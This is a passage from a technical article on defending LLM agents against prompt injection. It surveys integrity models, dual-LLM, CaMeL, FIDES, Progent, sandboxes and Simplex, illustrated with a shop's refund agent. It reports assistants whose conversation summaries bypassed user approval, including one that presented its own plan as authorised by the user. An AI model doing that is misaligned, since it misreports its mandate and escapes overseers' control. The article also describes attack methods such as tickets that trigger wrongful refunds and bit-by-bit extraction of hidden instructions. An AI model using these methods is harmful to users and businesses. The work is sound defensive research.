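Limiting an LLM to the logged-in user's permissions is also not enough when it reads text from other people. If an employee asks the LLM to summarise the day's tickets, it reads messages from two hundred strangers while holding the employee's right to issue refunds. EchoLeak exploited the same combination of outside text and a user's permissions. David C recommends a stricter rule, similar to NCC Group's, under which an LLM's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The LLM would then summarise the tickets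 without access to refunds, with little inconvenience to the shop. But an assistant that had read one outside email could no longer open its user's calendar, and many people want an assistant precisely so that it can use both together. Designers who need to allow this have to track which data came from whom.

### Checking every call again

A credential can become out of date while an LLM is working on a task. An employee may lose the right to issue refunds while an agent is still processing that employee's queue, or a customer may cancel a request. Complete mediation therefore requires the refund function to repeat its check on every call, using current records. It should confirm who made the request, whether that person may act on this order, and whether the shop has already refunded it. These checks are ordinary database queries, so they take little time compared with running the LLM.

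The check can prevent only actions that break a rule somebody has written. In EchoLeak, each access was permitted, and the harm came from sending the results outside. A limit on the total value of refunds per customer and per day would catch some abuse that checking each refund separately would miss.

David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine an attack, so denied tool calls may also expose it early. The shop could route an account's tickets to an employee after two or three denials. This would also prevent the repeated attempts that the higher success rates depend on, although an attacker with many accounts could spread the attempts among them.

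### Asking a person first

Human approval restores the decision the shop removed when it automated refunds, but it is less effective than it seems. If an employee handles 200 requests a day and one in a thousand is fraudulent, a fraudulent one appears about every five working days. Because almost every request is legitimate, people soon get into the habit of approving them without looking. Wang and colleagues also note that waiting for a person adds delay, which matters for an agent that makes dozens of tool calls per task.

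The employee may also lack the facts needed to decide. If the LLM writes the text on the approval screen, a prompt injection can make a harmful request sound routine. Ordinary code should therefore build the screen from the exact tool call and the original records, and the program should carry out only the call the employee saw. In the shop, the screen would show the order, its owner, the amount and the customer's own message.

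Compaction, which replaces earlier conversation with a summary, can bypass user approval. In the sessions that Fei and colleagues examined, Claude Code's summaries ended with an instruction to continue "without asking the user any further questions". They also cite a Codex user who reported that a summary described the assistant's own plan as authorised by the user. A program should store approvals outside the conversation so that no summary can create or extend one. Each approval should cover one specific action and have an expiry time.

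Approval works best when requests for it are rare. The shop could use fixed rules to pay small refunds on a customer's own recent orders, up to a daily limit, and send large or unusual ones to an employee. The employee might still approve a refund for a kettle that never cracked, but that could also have happened before the shop used an LLM.

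## Tracking untrusted data and checking each action outside the model

An employee using an approval screen judges one request at a time. A program can make part of that judgement if it records what the LLM had read before making the request. Whatever the LLM outputs, ordinary code can then enforce NCC Group's rule that a model should be trusted no more than the least trusted author of its input.

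### Biba's rule and the refund

In the 1970s Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation devised rules to stop unreliable data from corrupting important data. They give each piece of data and each running program an integrity level, which indicates how far other components can rely on it. Under the version called the low-water-mark policy, a program loses integrity when it reads something unreliable. Let *s* be the program (the subject) and *o* the data it reads (the object). According to the University of Illinois' *Integrity Policies* (2009), the program's level after each read becomes

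*i*(*s*) = min(*i*(*s*), *i*(*o*)),

where the *i*(*s*) on the right is the level before the read. The program may then change only things at or below its own level. An agent changes things by taking actions, so it may take an action *a* only if

*i*(*s*) ≥ *i*(*a*).

Suppose the shop assigns level 2 to its own instructions, its order records and refunds, and level 1 to anything a customer writes. Looking up an order and writing a summary for staff require only level 1, because neither changes anything important. The LLM starts each session at level 2.

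| Step | Level of the data or action | Level of the session afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The LLM reads the shop's instructions | 2 | min(2, 2) = 2 | |
| The LLM reads the ticket | 1 | min(2, 1) = 1 | |
| The LLM requests the record of order 1043 | 1 | 1 | Permitted, because 1 ≥ 1 |
| The LLM reads the record | 2 | min(1, 2) = 1 | |
| The LLM requests a refund | 2 | 1 | Denied, because 1 < 2 |
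| The LLM writes a summary for staff | 1 | 1 | Permitted, because 1 ≥ 1 |

This check stops a stranger who asks for a refund on someone else's order, however persuasive the ticket is, because it compares only levels. It also denies a refund to the customer whose kettle really did arrive cracked, because that ticket has level 1 too. Reading the reliable order record does not help, because a session's level never rises.

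Biba's other policies do not solve this problem. Under strict integrity, a program may read only data at or above its own level, so an LLM that could issue refunds could never read a ticket. Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, which is how an agent with no defence already works.

The later Clark–Wilson model lets a certified procedure accept untrusted input if, for every possible value, the procedure either rejects the input or turns it into valid data. In the shop, such a procedure could take the order number from a ticket, confirm that the order belongs to the ticket's author, and return a reference with level 2. Security engineers use the term "endorsement" for deliberately raising a label in this way.

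### Labels on individual values

Assigning a single trust level to a whole session is crude, because one unreliable sentence affects every later action. Information-flow control instead labels individual values, carries the labels through each computation, and checks them at sinks. Integrity labels record who may have influenced a value, and confidentiality labels record who may read it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how labels combine. If Ann, Ben and Cora may read one document and Ben, Cora and Dan may read another, only Ben and Cora may read a text made from both. Integrity labels combine by union, so if the same groups could write to the two documents, any of the four people may have influenced the combined text.

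Labels are easy to carry through ordinary code because it is clear which inputs affect each result, as when a program adds two numbers. An LLM's output may depend on any word in its input, so a cautious tracker has to give the output the label of the least trusted word. Much of the work on securing agents therefore focuses on keeping untrusted text away from the LLM that chooses the actions.

### Patterns that limit what an agent can do

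Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They describe six designs for agents with narrower tasks. All six follow the principle that once an LLM has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

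The strictest is the action selector, in which the LLM converts a request into one of a fixed set of actions and never receives the results. A shop's chatbot might send a link to the customer's latest order or open the page for changing a password. Text planted in an order record cannot influence the LLM, because the LLM never reads the record. The drawback, as with the shop's fixed database queries, is that the LLM can handle only requests that programmers anticipated.

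A looser pattern gives each document to a separate LLM that can return only a simple answer. To collect the month's invoices, for example, the program asks one LLM per file whether the file is an invoice and accepts only yes or no. An attacker can write a file that the LLM misclassifies as an invoice, but they could also get a file into the collection by sending a real invoice.

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the LLM lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their manager, it plans to read the calendar and then email the manager. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry cannot add a call or change the recipient, but it can change what the email says. The protection is also weak if the planned tools are powerful. If the plan is to find and move files, a hidden instruction could still make the assistant move confidential ones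 to a public folder.

These three patterns assume that the user's own request is harmless or can do little damage. Context minimisation protects against a hostile user. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount, the program has the LLM turn the request into a database query, then deletes the customer's message before the LLM writes the answer. The remaining pattern, the dual LLM, has a more flexible version that generates code.

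### A planning model and a reading model

Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern in 2023. A privileged LLM receives the user's request, plans the work and calls tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined LLM reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary code, called the orchestrator, passes data between them.

Suppose an employee asks the support service to forward the complaint in ticket 88 to the supplier of the product it mentions. The planning model sends the reading model a request for the product's name. The orchestrator stores the answer in a variable and passes only the variable's name to the planning model. The planning model then requests a supplier look-up and an email, using variable names in both calls, and the orchestrator fills in the values as it runs each call. An instruction in the ticket can make the reading model return the wrong product, but the planning model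 never receives the instruction, so it cannot follow it.

The reading model can still do harm through the text it produces. If it drafts a reply to an outsider with the user's other emails in its input, an injection could make it include the contents of those emails in the reply. The orchestrator would then send a reply that no trusted component had examined.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, addresses this by tracking the values as well. Its planning model writes a short program for each request. A custom interpreter runs the program, tags every value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call. These tags are called capabilities in CaMeL, but they describe values, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access to objects. In the shop, a policy could require the refund amount to come from an order record, so the interpreter would reject an amount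 that came from a ticket.

### FIDES and selective hiding

A fixed program suits tasks whose steps are known in advance. Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built FIDES for the more common kind of agent, in which the LLM chooses each tool call after receiving the result of the last one. FIDES labels every tool result and moves any part that would lower the integrity of the planner's context into a variable. The rest stays visible, so the planner might receive an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body.

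The planner can pass a hidden value to a tool, ask a quarantined LLM about it, or open it and accept the lower trust level. A policy can set different requirements for each part of a tool call. When the planner sends a message, the recipient and the decision to send must come from trusted data, but the text may come from a web page.

Some tasks require the planner to act on information from untrusted data. For example, a user may ask the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. When the planner asks the quarantined LLM whether there is a meeting, FIDES can restrict the answer to yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, too little to contain an instruction, so the policy may let the planner act on it. In response to a second question, the quarantined LLM extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar.

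The shop could use the same method to ask whether a ticket reports damage, and a yes could permit a refund on the ticket author's own order. However, this single yes-or-no answer decides the refund, so a customer who misleads the model that reads the ticket still gets the money.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) requires the fewest changes to an existing agent. It places a check between the agent and its tools, which applies a policy to each call. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. Rules that forbid take priority, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

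An LLM writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. That policy is often too narrow. For example, if the user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice, the policy at first allows only a search for that email. Alice asks in the email for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the agent also needs permission to read those messages and post the summary. An attacker could ask for new permissions by email in the same way.

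Progent therefore treats wider and narrower policies differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. An LLM may propose a new policy *P*′ after any step, but Progent adopts it automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, checks this for every possible argument. Any other update needs approval from a person or a preset rule. A manipulated LLM can thus propose extra permissions but cannot grant them.

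The strength of this guarantee depends on the policy and the approver. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that writing complete policies by hand is error-prone. Progent also checks an argument's value but not its source. A rule that allows refunds of up to 50 euros would accept a 50-euro refund whether the amount came from the order record or from a stranger's ticket.

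Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, propose a stricter check called IntentCap, which specifies the source that may fill each field of a request. For the shop's refund function, the assignment might look like this:

| Field of the refund request | Only permitted source |
|---|---|
| Order | The ticket author's own orders, according to the login session |
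| Amount | The order record |
| Recipient | The card that paid for the order |
| Stated reason | The ticket |

The customer with the cracked kettle could then get a refund, but a ticket that named someone else's order could not change where the money went. In a preliminary test on 3,746 recorded events from four benchmarks, IntentCap accepted no unsafe action. When the researchers merged all the sources into one trusted source, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have denied. They have not yet tested the system against attackers who adapt to it.

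The designs differ in how much work they take to adopt. Narisetty and colleagues classify Progent as suitable for adding to an existing agent, and the dual LLM, CaMeL and FIDES as requiring a new agent or planner.

| Design | What has to be reliable | What ordinary code checks | What developers must rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The fixed actions | That the LLM chose a listed action | Every supported task |
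| Dual LLM | The user's request and the orchestrator | That untrusted text never reaches the planner | The code that runs the agent |
| CaMeL | The user's request, interpreter, tags and policies | The tags on each argument | The agent, which must now write programs |
| FIDES | The user's request, labels and policies | The labels on the context and each argument | The planner, and labels for each tool's results |
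| Progent | The user's request, the rules and the approver | The tool's name and argument values | Nothing inside the agent |

### What AgentDojo measures

Most of these systems have been tested on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated settings. Depending on the setting, an agent manages an office worker's email and calendar, uses Slack, books travel or handles a bank account. The settings contain made-up data and working tools, so a bank transfer changes a simulated balance.

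| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In each combination, the agent works on a user's task while reading data that includes an instruction serving an attacker's goal. One user task is to pay the bill in a file, and one attacker's goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

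The benchmark reports three figures. Utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of combinations in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. Program code, rather than an LLM, determines each result by inspecting the simulated accounts and messages, because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool an LLM judge.

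More capable models were often easier to attack in the original tests. Weak models failed to complete the attacker's task even when they attempted it, so a low attack success rate does not always indicate good security.

### Results and their cost in completed tasks

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It processed about 2.8 times as much input text and produced about 2.7 times as much output, which raises the cost of each task.

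Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hiding untrusted data in variables reduced the number to 21. These attacks still succeeded because the planner sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. With policy checks on, AgentDojo's own code reported three successes, but the team counted none because it excluded cases in which the policy permitted the action or the attack altered only text. The result therefore shows only that no attack broke the policy.

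The same study measured how much Biba's rule limits an agent's ability to complete tasks. One version of the agent kept a single label for its whole context and lost permissions after reading untrusted data, much as in the refund example. The table shows the share of tasks each version completed when nobody attacked it.

| Setting | No defence | One label for the whole context | FIDES with policy checks |
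|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Selective hiding recovered part of the loss in three settings. It made travel tasks harder, because the policy already allowed most travel tools after an untrusted read and GPT-4o worked poorly with variables. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with the stronger model o1, so better planners should reduce this part of the loss.

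Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. FIDES is designed to block the payment that follows, so it cannot complete these tasks. By the researchers' classification, about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads. The share is much higher at a support desk, where nearly every ticket works this way. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on tasks of this kind and found that many had scored well on earlier benchmarks by keeping outside information from the agent. None combined strong security with high utility and short delays.

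On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent lowered the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. The first policy, without later updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. To simulate a careless user, Shi, He and colleagues approved every request for wider permissions. The guarantee about unapproved permissions therefore gave no protection in this test, and the low rates reflect how well the LLM wrote policies. A careful approver should do better, and would have little to review, since only 6% of updates needed approval.

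These figures do not rank the systems. The studies used different models and counted successes differently.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of the attacks in these tests are older than the defences. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defence against any particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Input filters and specially trained models had also scored well on fixed tests, but most of those that researchers later re-examined failed against attackers who adapted to them.

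Checks on actions may hold up better than filters. An attacker who fools an LLM behind Progent still needs a permitted tool call that does the damage, whereas fooling a filter is enough. Narisetty and colleagues tested this with an attack written for Progent. They ran three of AgentDojo's settings three times, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write the policies.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
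|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adapted attack did no better than the standard one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the researchers tried only one attack template on eight user tasks per setting. They suspect that their changes made the injected instruction less forceful. If so, the low figure partly reflects a poor attack. The agent was also so weak that no attack worked in the office setting, even without a defence. The researchers' company builds security tools on the same approach, though they state these limits.

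Progent also hindered the agent more here than in its developers' tests. The agent completed far fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many LLM calls for each, probably in part because a small model wrote the policies.

### When the labels are wrong

Every system that tracks data depends on the label the data receives on arrival. These systems usually treat whatever the user types as trusted, but users also paste text from emails and web pages. If an employee copies a customer's message into the chat window and asks the LLM to deal with it, the tracker labels the customer's words as trusted input from the employee, and every later check relies on that wrong label.

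Developers can make the same mistake when they connect a tool. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data with no label as trusted, so one forgotten label removes the protection without causing an error. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted by default would be safer, but tools would then stop working until someone labelled their results.

In their published results, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so their labels matched the test exactly. A shop has no list of future attacks, so it has to decide for itself whether to trust a field such as a product name supplied by an outside seller.

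### Flows that the labels miss

Data can influence a result without being copied into it. Suppose a program marks a refund as approved by default and cancels the approval if the reading model finds the complaint implausible. A tracker that labels only the values a program changes would mark the approval as untrusted only if the program cancels it. If the model finds the complaint plausible, the approval keeps the shop's label, even though the complaint's author decided the outcome.

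Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found this gap in CaMeL. Their example in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* uses a secret bank balance instead of a refund. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch a program takes, so a variable that stays unchanged can reveal the balance while still labeled public. Computer scientists have known about this weakness in run-time tracking for decades.

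They found another leak outside the tracked program, in the ordinary Python code that runs CaMeL's interpreter and retries after a failure. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit of it. One bit would hardly matter, but the retry code does not track this leak, so an attacker who can trigger many attempts could recover the whole secret bit by bit. CaMeL's developers had already demonstrated two other indirect leaks and described the system as vulnerable to them.

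FIDES deliberately leaves some of these flows untracked. Its guarantee covers data that a program copies or computes from a secret, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of tools. Costa and colleagues argue that a stronger guarantee would in practice prevent the agent from using any publicly visible tool after reading a secret.

Garby and colleagues responded with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every step of a computation passes the labels on. A program can raise a label only through an explicit endorsement command, so a reviewer can find each exception by searching for that command. They proved that LLMbda programs satisfy a form of noninterference. For integrity, this means changing the untrusted inputs does not change the probability of any trusted result, except by affecting whether the program finishes. They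 checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean, which verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The proof applies to the same interpreter that calls the LLM.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, two of 1,296 attacks on an agent written in LLMbda succeeded. These successes do not contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that the interpreter enforces the labels and policy it receives. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's score.

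### False text that breaks no rule

An attacker may want only to change what the LLM writes. For instance, an email can make the reading model produce an empty summary, which the planner will deliver as requested. As with the job advertisement that made a chatbot report no vacancies, every tool call is legitimate, so checking tool calls does not stop the attack.

Progent's developers exclude such attacks from its scope, along with attacks that use only the permissions the task requires. For example, a seller could plant text that makes a shopping agent prefer the seller's kettle to an equally suitable one, and the purchase would still satisfy every rule about price and payment.

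A policy can require the text itself to come from trusted data, but then the agent could not summarise emails from outsiders. The shop can instead mark the summary as unverified and show it beside the customer's own message, as on the approval screen. Labels cannot protect against a customer who lies about a cracked kettle, because they record who made a statement, not whether it is true.

### What a proof covers

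Noninterference is too strict for many useful agents, since people often want outside messages to affect what an agent discloses. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) therefore compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan, and the same monitor code permits or denies each call, but the reference agent's LLM never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if everything it leaks could also leak from the reference agent.

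Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If an injected instruction makes the agent send the calendar, it reveals nothing that a genuine request would not, so the agent is still secure under the definition. If the injection also makes the agent send a password-reset code, the agent is insecure, because the reference agent never sends the code.

A fence is a monitor that permanently withdraws tools when the agent first reads untrusted content, similar to Biba's rule with two levels. Dongol's main result is that if the fence withdraws every tool an injection could call, the agent is secure under this definition whatever its plan. The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the proof and the verdicts on 25 small example agents. One example shows that raising the fence after the first untrusted read can be too late, because the LLM may follow an injection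 before the tools are withdrawn.

The theorem has conditions that a buyer could easily overlook:

- Each injection causes a single tool call, not a series of steps.
- The moments at which the LLM obeys do not depend on secrets or on the monitor's refusals.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their exact timing.
- The agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted content, which excludes agents whose LLM chooses every call as it goes.

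The definition also covers only leaks. Dongol excludes attacks that make an agent act without revealing anything, and the shop's wrongful refund is one of these. A fence that withdrew the refund function would still block the attack because the call would fail, but the theorem does not guarantee this. The proof also assumes that the planner interpreted the user's request correctly and that the real software behaves like the model in the proof.

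The definition also does not require the agent to be useful. A monitor that denies every call satisfies it, so the shop would have to test separately whether customers with cracked kettles get their money back.

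## Sandboxes, independent checks and safe fallbacks

Origin labels and policies for tool calls mainly suit agents built around an LLM. Older engineering methods limit the damage from any component that may misbehave, whether it is an LLM, a malware classifier or a neural network that steers a vehicle. They restrict what the component's output can do, so they help with accidental failures as well as attacks.

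### What a sandbox contains

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what the code running in it can reach. Developers usually build one from several layers.

The most basic layer is the process. The operating system gives each process its own memory, so if a malformed model file corrupts the loader's memory, the refund function in another process keeps working. A container adds a private set of files and limits on processor time and memory. Containers on one machine share the core of the operating system, whereas each virtual machine runs its own operating system on top of a hypervisor, a smaller program that divides up the hardware. Network rules list the addresses that the sandboxed code may contact. The shop can also keep passwords out of the sandbox. If a separate program holds the payment password and makes the payment, an attacker who takes over the model's container does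 not find the password there.

| Layer | Damage it contains | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Separate process | Crashes and memory corruption in the model's loader | The process can use every file and connection its account allows |
| Container or virtual machine | Changes to other programs' files; excessive use of processor and memory | Code may escape through a flaw in the shared operating system or the hypervisor |
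| Network rules | Connections to unlisted addresses, including internal management pages | Data can leave through a listed address |
| Separate credentials | Theft of passwords; use of accounts the job does not need | Misuse of the account the job does need |

The programs Flowise generated got past a blocklist, but they could have done far less harm in a container with no network connection and no stored passwords.

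A sandbox cannot stop the misuse of a permission it grants. Suppose the shop's LLM runs in a flawless container with a single permitted connection, to the refund function. Rightful and wrongful refund requests both travel over that connection. The sandbox can check where a request goes but has no record of who owns the order, and closing the connection would stop every refund. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) likewise point out in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a string that is harmless in a sandboxed chatbot can be dangerous in an agent that has permission to write to a database.

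*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such failures and concludes that a program should not automatically carry out an action because a model's output calls for it. Each opening in the sandbox therefore needs a check based on what the action would do.

### The refund as a certified procedure

Certified procedures from the Clark–Wilson model can make such checks. David Clark and David Wilson published the model in 1987, basing it on how businesses keep their accounts correct. Only certified procedures may change protected data, and a separate verification program confirms that the data still satisfies the stated rules. The system keeps a list of which users may run which procedure on which data, and each procedure writes a log detailed enough to reconstruct what it did. Only the person who certifies a procedure may change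 its entry in the list, and that person may not run it.

Nobody can certify that an LLM handles every untrusted input safely, so the LLM stays outside the certified code, which treats the LLM's output as untrusted input, just like text from the public ticket form.

For the shop, the protected data are the orders, payments and refunds. Let *p* be the price paid for an order, *n* the number of refunds already made on it, and *c* the highest amount the shop will refund without an employee. The procedure may pay an amount *a* only if

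*n* = 0 and 0 < *a* ≤ min(*p*, *c*).

A refund then takes these steps:

1. The support service passes on the LLM's proposed order and amount, together with the ticket number, which the server assigned.
2. The procedure looks up the ticket's author and the order in the shop's own records. If the order belongs to someone else, it stops.
3. It locks the order record, reads *p* and *n* from it, and tests the condition.
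4. It records the refund before releasing the lock.
5. It tells the payment company to return the money to the card that paid, and attaches a unique refund number.
6. It logs the ticket, the order, the amount and the result.

The kettle cost 40 euros and the refund ceiling is 50 euros, so a first refund of 40 euros goes through. A refund request for a 120-euro coffee machine goes to an employee.

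The lock matters because an agent may send the same tool call twice within milliseconds. Without it, both calls could read *n* = 0 before either recorded a refund, and the shop would pay twice. The unique refund number also prevents a double payment when the payment company's reply gets lost and the program tries again. Each night, the verification program can compare all recorded refunds with the orders and the payment company's statement.

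Many products instead check the LLM's output against a schema, which lists the required fields and the type and range of each. A schema catches malformed output before it causes errors in the next program, but it can't check the shop's rules, which depend on records outside the output.

| What the LLM requests | Schema check | Certified procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 euros on order 1043, for its owner | Accepts | Pays |
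| 40 euros on a stranger's order | Accepts | Rejects: wrong owner |
| 45 euros on order 1043 | Accepts | Rejects: more than the price paid |
| 40 euros on order 1043 again | Accepts | Rejects: already refunded |
| "Everything" on order 1043 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 40 euros for a kettle that never cracked | Accepts | Pays |

As the last row shows, the procedure does not verify whether a complaint is true, but a dishonest customer can collect at most 50 euros per order, and only once.

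A narrow output schema does not prevent leaks of secret information either. nccdavid imagines a service that asks an LLM to rate jokes and returns only "funny" or "unfunny". An attacker submits a "joke" that tells the LLM to answer "funny" if its hidden instructions begin with a letter from A to M. Five questions like this can identify the first letter, and the attacker can then repeat the process for the next. The LLM may answer wrongly, but repeating each question makes the result more reliable.

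Certifying a procedure should also be kept separate from running it when AI programming tools are used. An agent that could both edit and call the refund procedure could write its own exceptions, so a person who does not depend on that agent should approve every code change.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The refund procedure can check each request because its rules concern stored records. Commands that steer a machine often cannot be checked this way, because a slight left turn may be right or wrong depending on what happens next. Control engineers developed the Simplex design for this situation.

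*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to replace software in a running plant. Factories kept outdated controllers because a faulty update could halt production. The standard protection, having several copies of a program vote on each output, did not make updates easier. If engineers upgraded one copy out of three, the other two outvoted it, and if they upgraded two, the new copies outvoted the old one even when a bug made them wrong. Simplex instead combines components that may give different outputs as long as each meets the safety requirements. Sha and colleagues compare this to the oxygen masks in an aeroplane, which can replace the pressurised cabin only for keeping passengers alive.

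*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting as a simple example of the principle. A fast sorter that is too complicated to verify runs in its own virtual machine, where it can rearrange the items in a list but cannot add, delete or alter any. Verified code then checks in one pass that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow, verified sorter does the job instead, so the final list is correct whatever the fast sorter does.

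When the software controls a machine, the monitor checks the state that each command would lead to. The complex controller stays in charge while the simple controller could still recover the machine, and the monitor switches to the simple one before the machine reaches a state it couldn't recover from. According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within limits that a secondary controller can handle. The secondary controller uses the Boeing 747's control laws, which have been in service for more than 25 years.

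Simplex needs a sandbox as well as a monitor, because faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one, which must run on time and must work correctly despite all the faults the designers planned for.

### A neural network under supervision

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems around small neural networks. A hypervisor divided one computer into two virtual machines. One ran the network, while the other ran the monitor and the simple controller and had sole access to the motors.

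The first system balanced a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. Let *x* be its state, made up of two angles and the speeds at which they change. The monitor computed an index

*I*(*x*) = *x*ᵀ*Px*,

where *P* is a fixed table of numbers that the researchers calculated beforehand from a model of the pendulum and its simple controller. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced. Below 1, the simple controller should be able to recover. The monitor took control away from the network when the index reached 1 and gave it back only once the index had dropped below 0.1, because a single threshold could have made the two controllers alternate rapidly. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and the simple controller took over and steadied it.

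A strict guarantee would require the monitor to predict the next state, because one bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region before the next check. The researchers left this prediction out to save computing time. They relied instead on a cautious estimate of the region and never saw such a failure. The network also had to produce each output within 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 outputs took 3.98 milliseconds.

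The second system was a rover that drove along a corridor about 20 metres long. As the rover neared an obstacle, its monitor used distances from a laser scanner to limit the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then to stop the rover. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They then simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands, from a maximum of 1 metre per second to 2. The monitor slowed the rover in the bends, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

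The test supports the design, but the researchers acknowledge that the attack was mild. The rover's side zones were smaller than a cautious design would require, because larger ones would have made it stop constantly in a corridor two metres wide. The researchers justified the smaller zones partly by the network's maximum speed of 1 metre per second, but their simulated attacker removed that limit. The network and the monitor also both used the laser scanner's distances, so an attacker who fooled the scanner could mislead both.

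Later work applies Simplex to larger systems. In *GURU* (2026), a rules engine selects the output of either learned agents or a conventional, validated algorithm. The agents and the algorithm should differ in design, because identical copies of a program share its faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) pairs learned and conventional components for perception instead of control. It also describes an earlier variant in which the safe controller sends some information to the complex one to avoid unnecessary switches.

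### When no safe fallback exists

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a fallback only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. For example, the rover can stop, and the shop can leave a ticket for an employee. The ticket makes the customer wait a day longer but keeps money from going to the wrong person.

An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fallback has to be a second working controller. In other systems, neither action nor inaction is safe. A hospital's mail server may delay an urgent test result if it holds back every doubtful attachment, and may let in malware if it delivers them all. The factory whose model shuts down production has a similar problem, because nccdavid considers it much harder to decide when to overrule a model that reports a danger than to add checks for dangers it misses.

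Simplex also requires a monitor that can detect danger, and many tasks have no clear boundary between safe and unsafe results. No simple program can tell whether a summary of a medical record omits a crucial fact. Evtimov and colleagues found that many applications have no simple rule for recognising an invalid input or choosing a safe response to one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud infrastructure. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is correct remains probabilistic.

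Switching to a fallback controller cannot undo an irreversible action, such as an agent emailing a confidential file, so any check has to come before the action.

An attacker may want to trigger the fallback. If an employee can handle 200 tickets a day, 1,000 suspicious ones create a five-day backlog for honest customers. Limiting the number of tickets per account helps, as does a separate queue for accounts without orders.

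### Keeping up with new model versions

Checks and fallbacks also have to keep working when the model changes. Evtimov and colleagues found deployed systems in which the code that used a model's outputs expected them to follow a particular distribution. Some of these systems relied on stored outputs, so engineers had to keep the old model running beside the new one until the new one had produced enough data. As a result, security flaws in the models often persisted for a long time.

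In the shop, a model might give each complaint a damage score from 0 to 1, and the program might refund automatically above 0.8. Suppose 30% of complaints pass this threshold. A retrained model resists manipulation better but generally gives lower scores, so only 15% of the same complaints pass and automatic refunds halve. Before releasing the safer model, the team has to choose a new threshold using the new model's scores, which delays the release. It can shorten the delay by keeping the threshold in a single function released with each model version.

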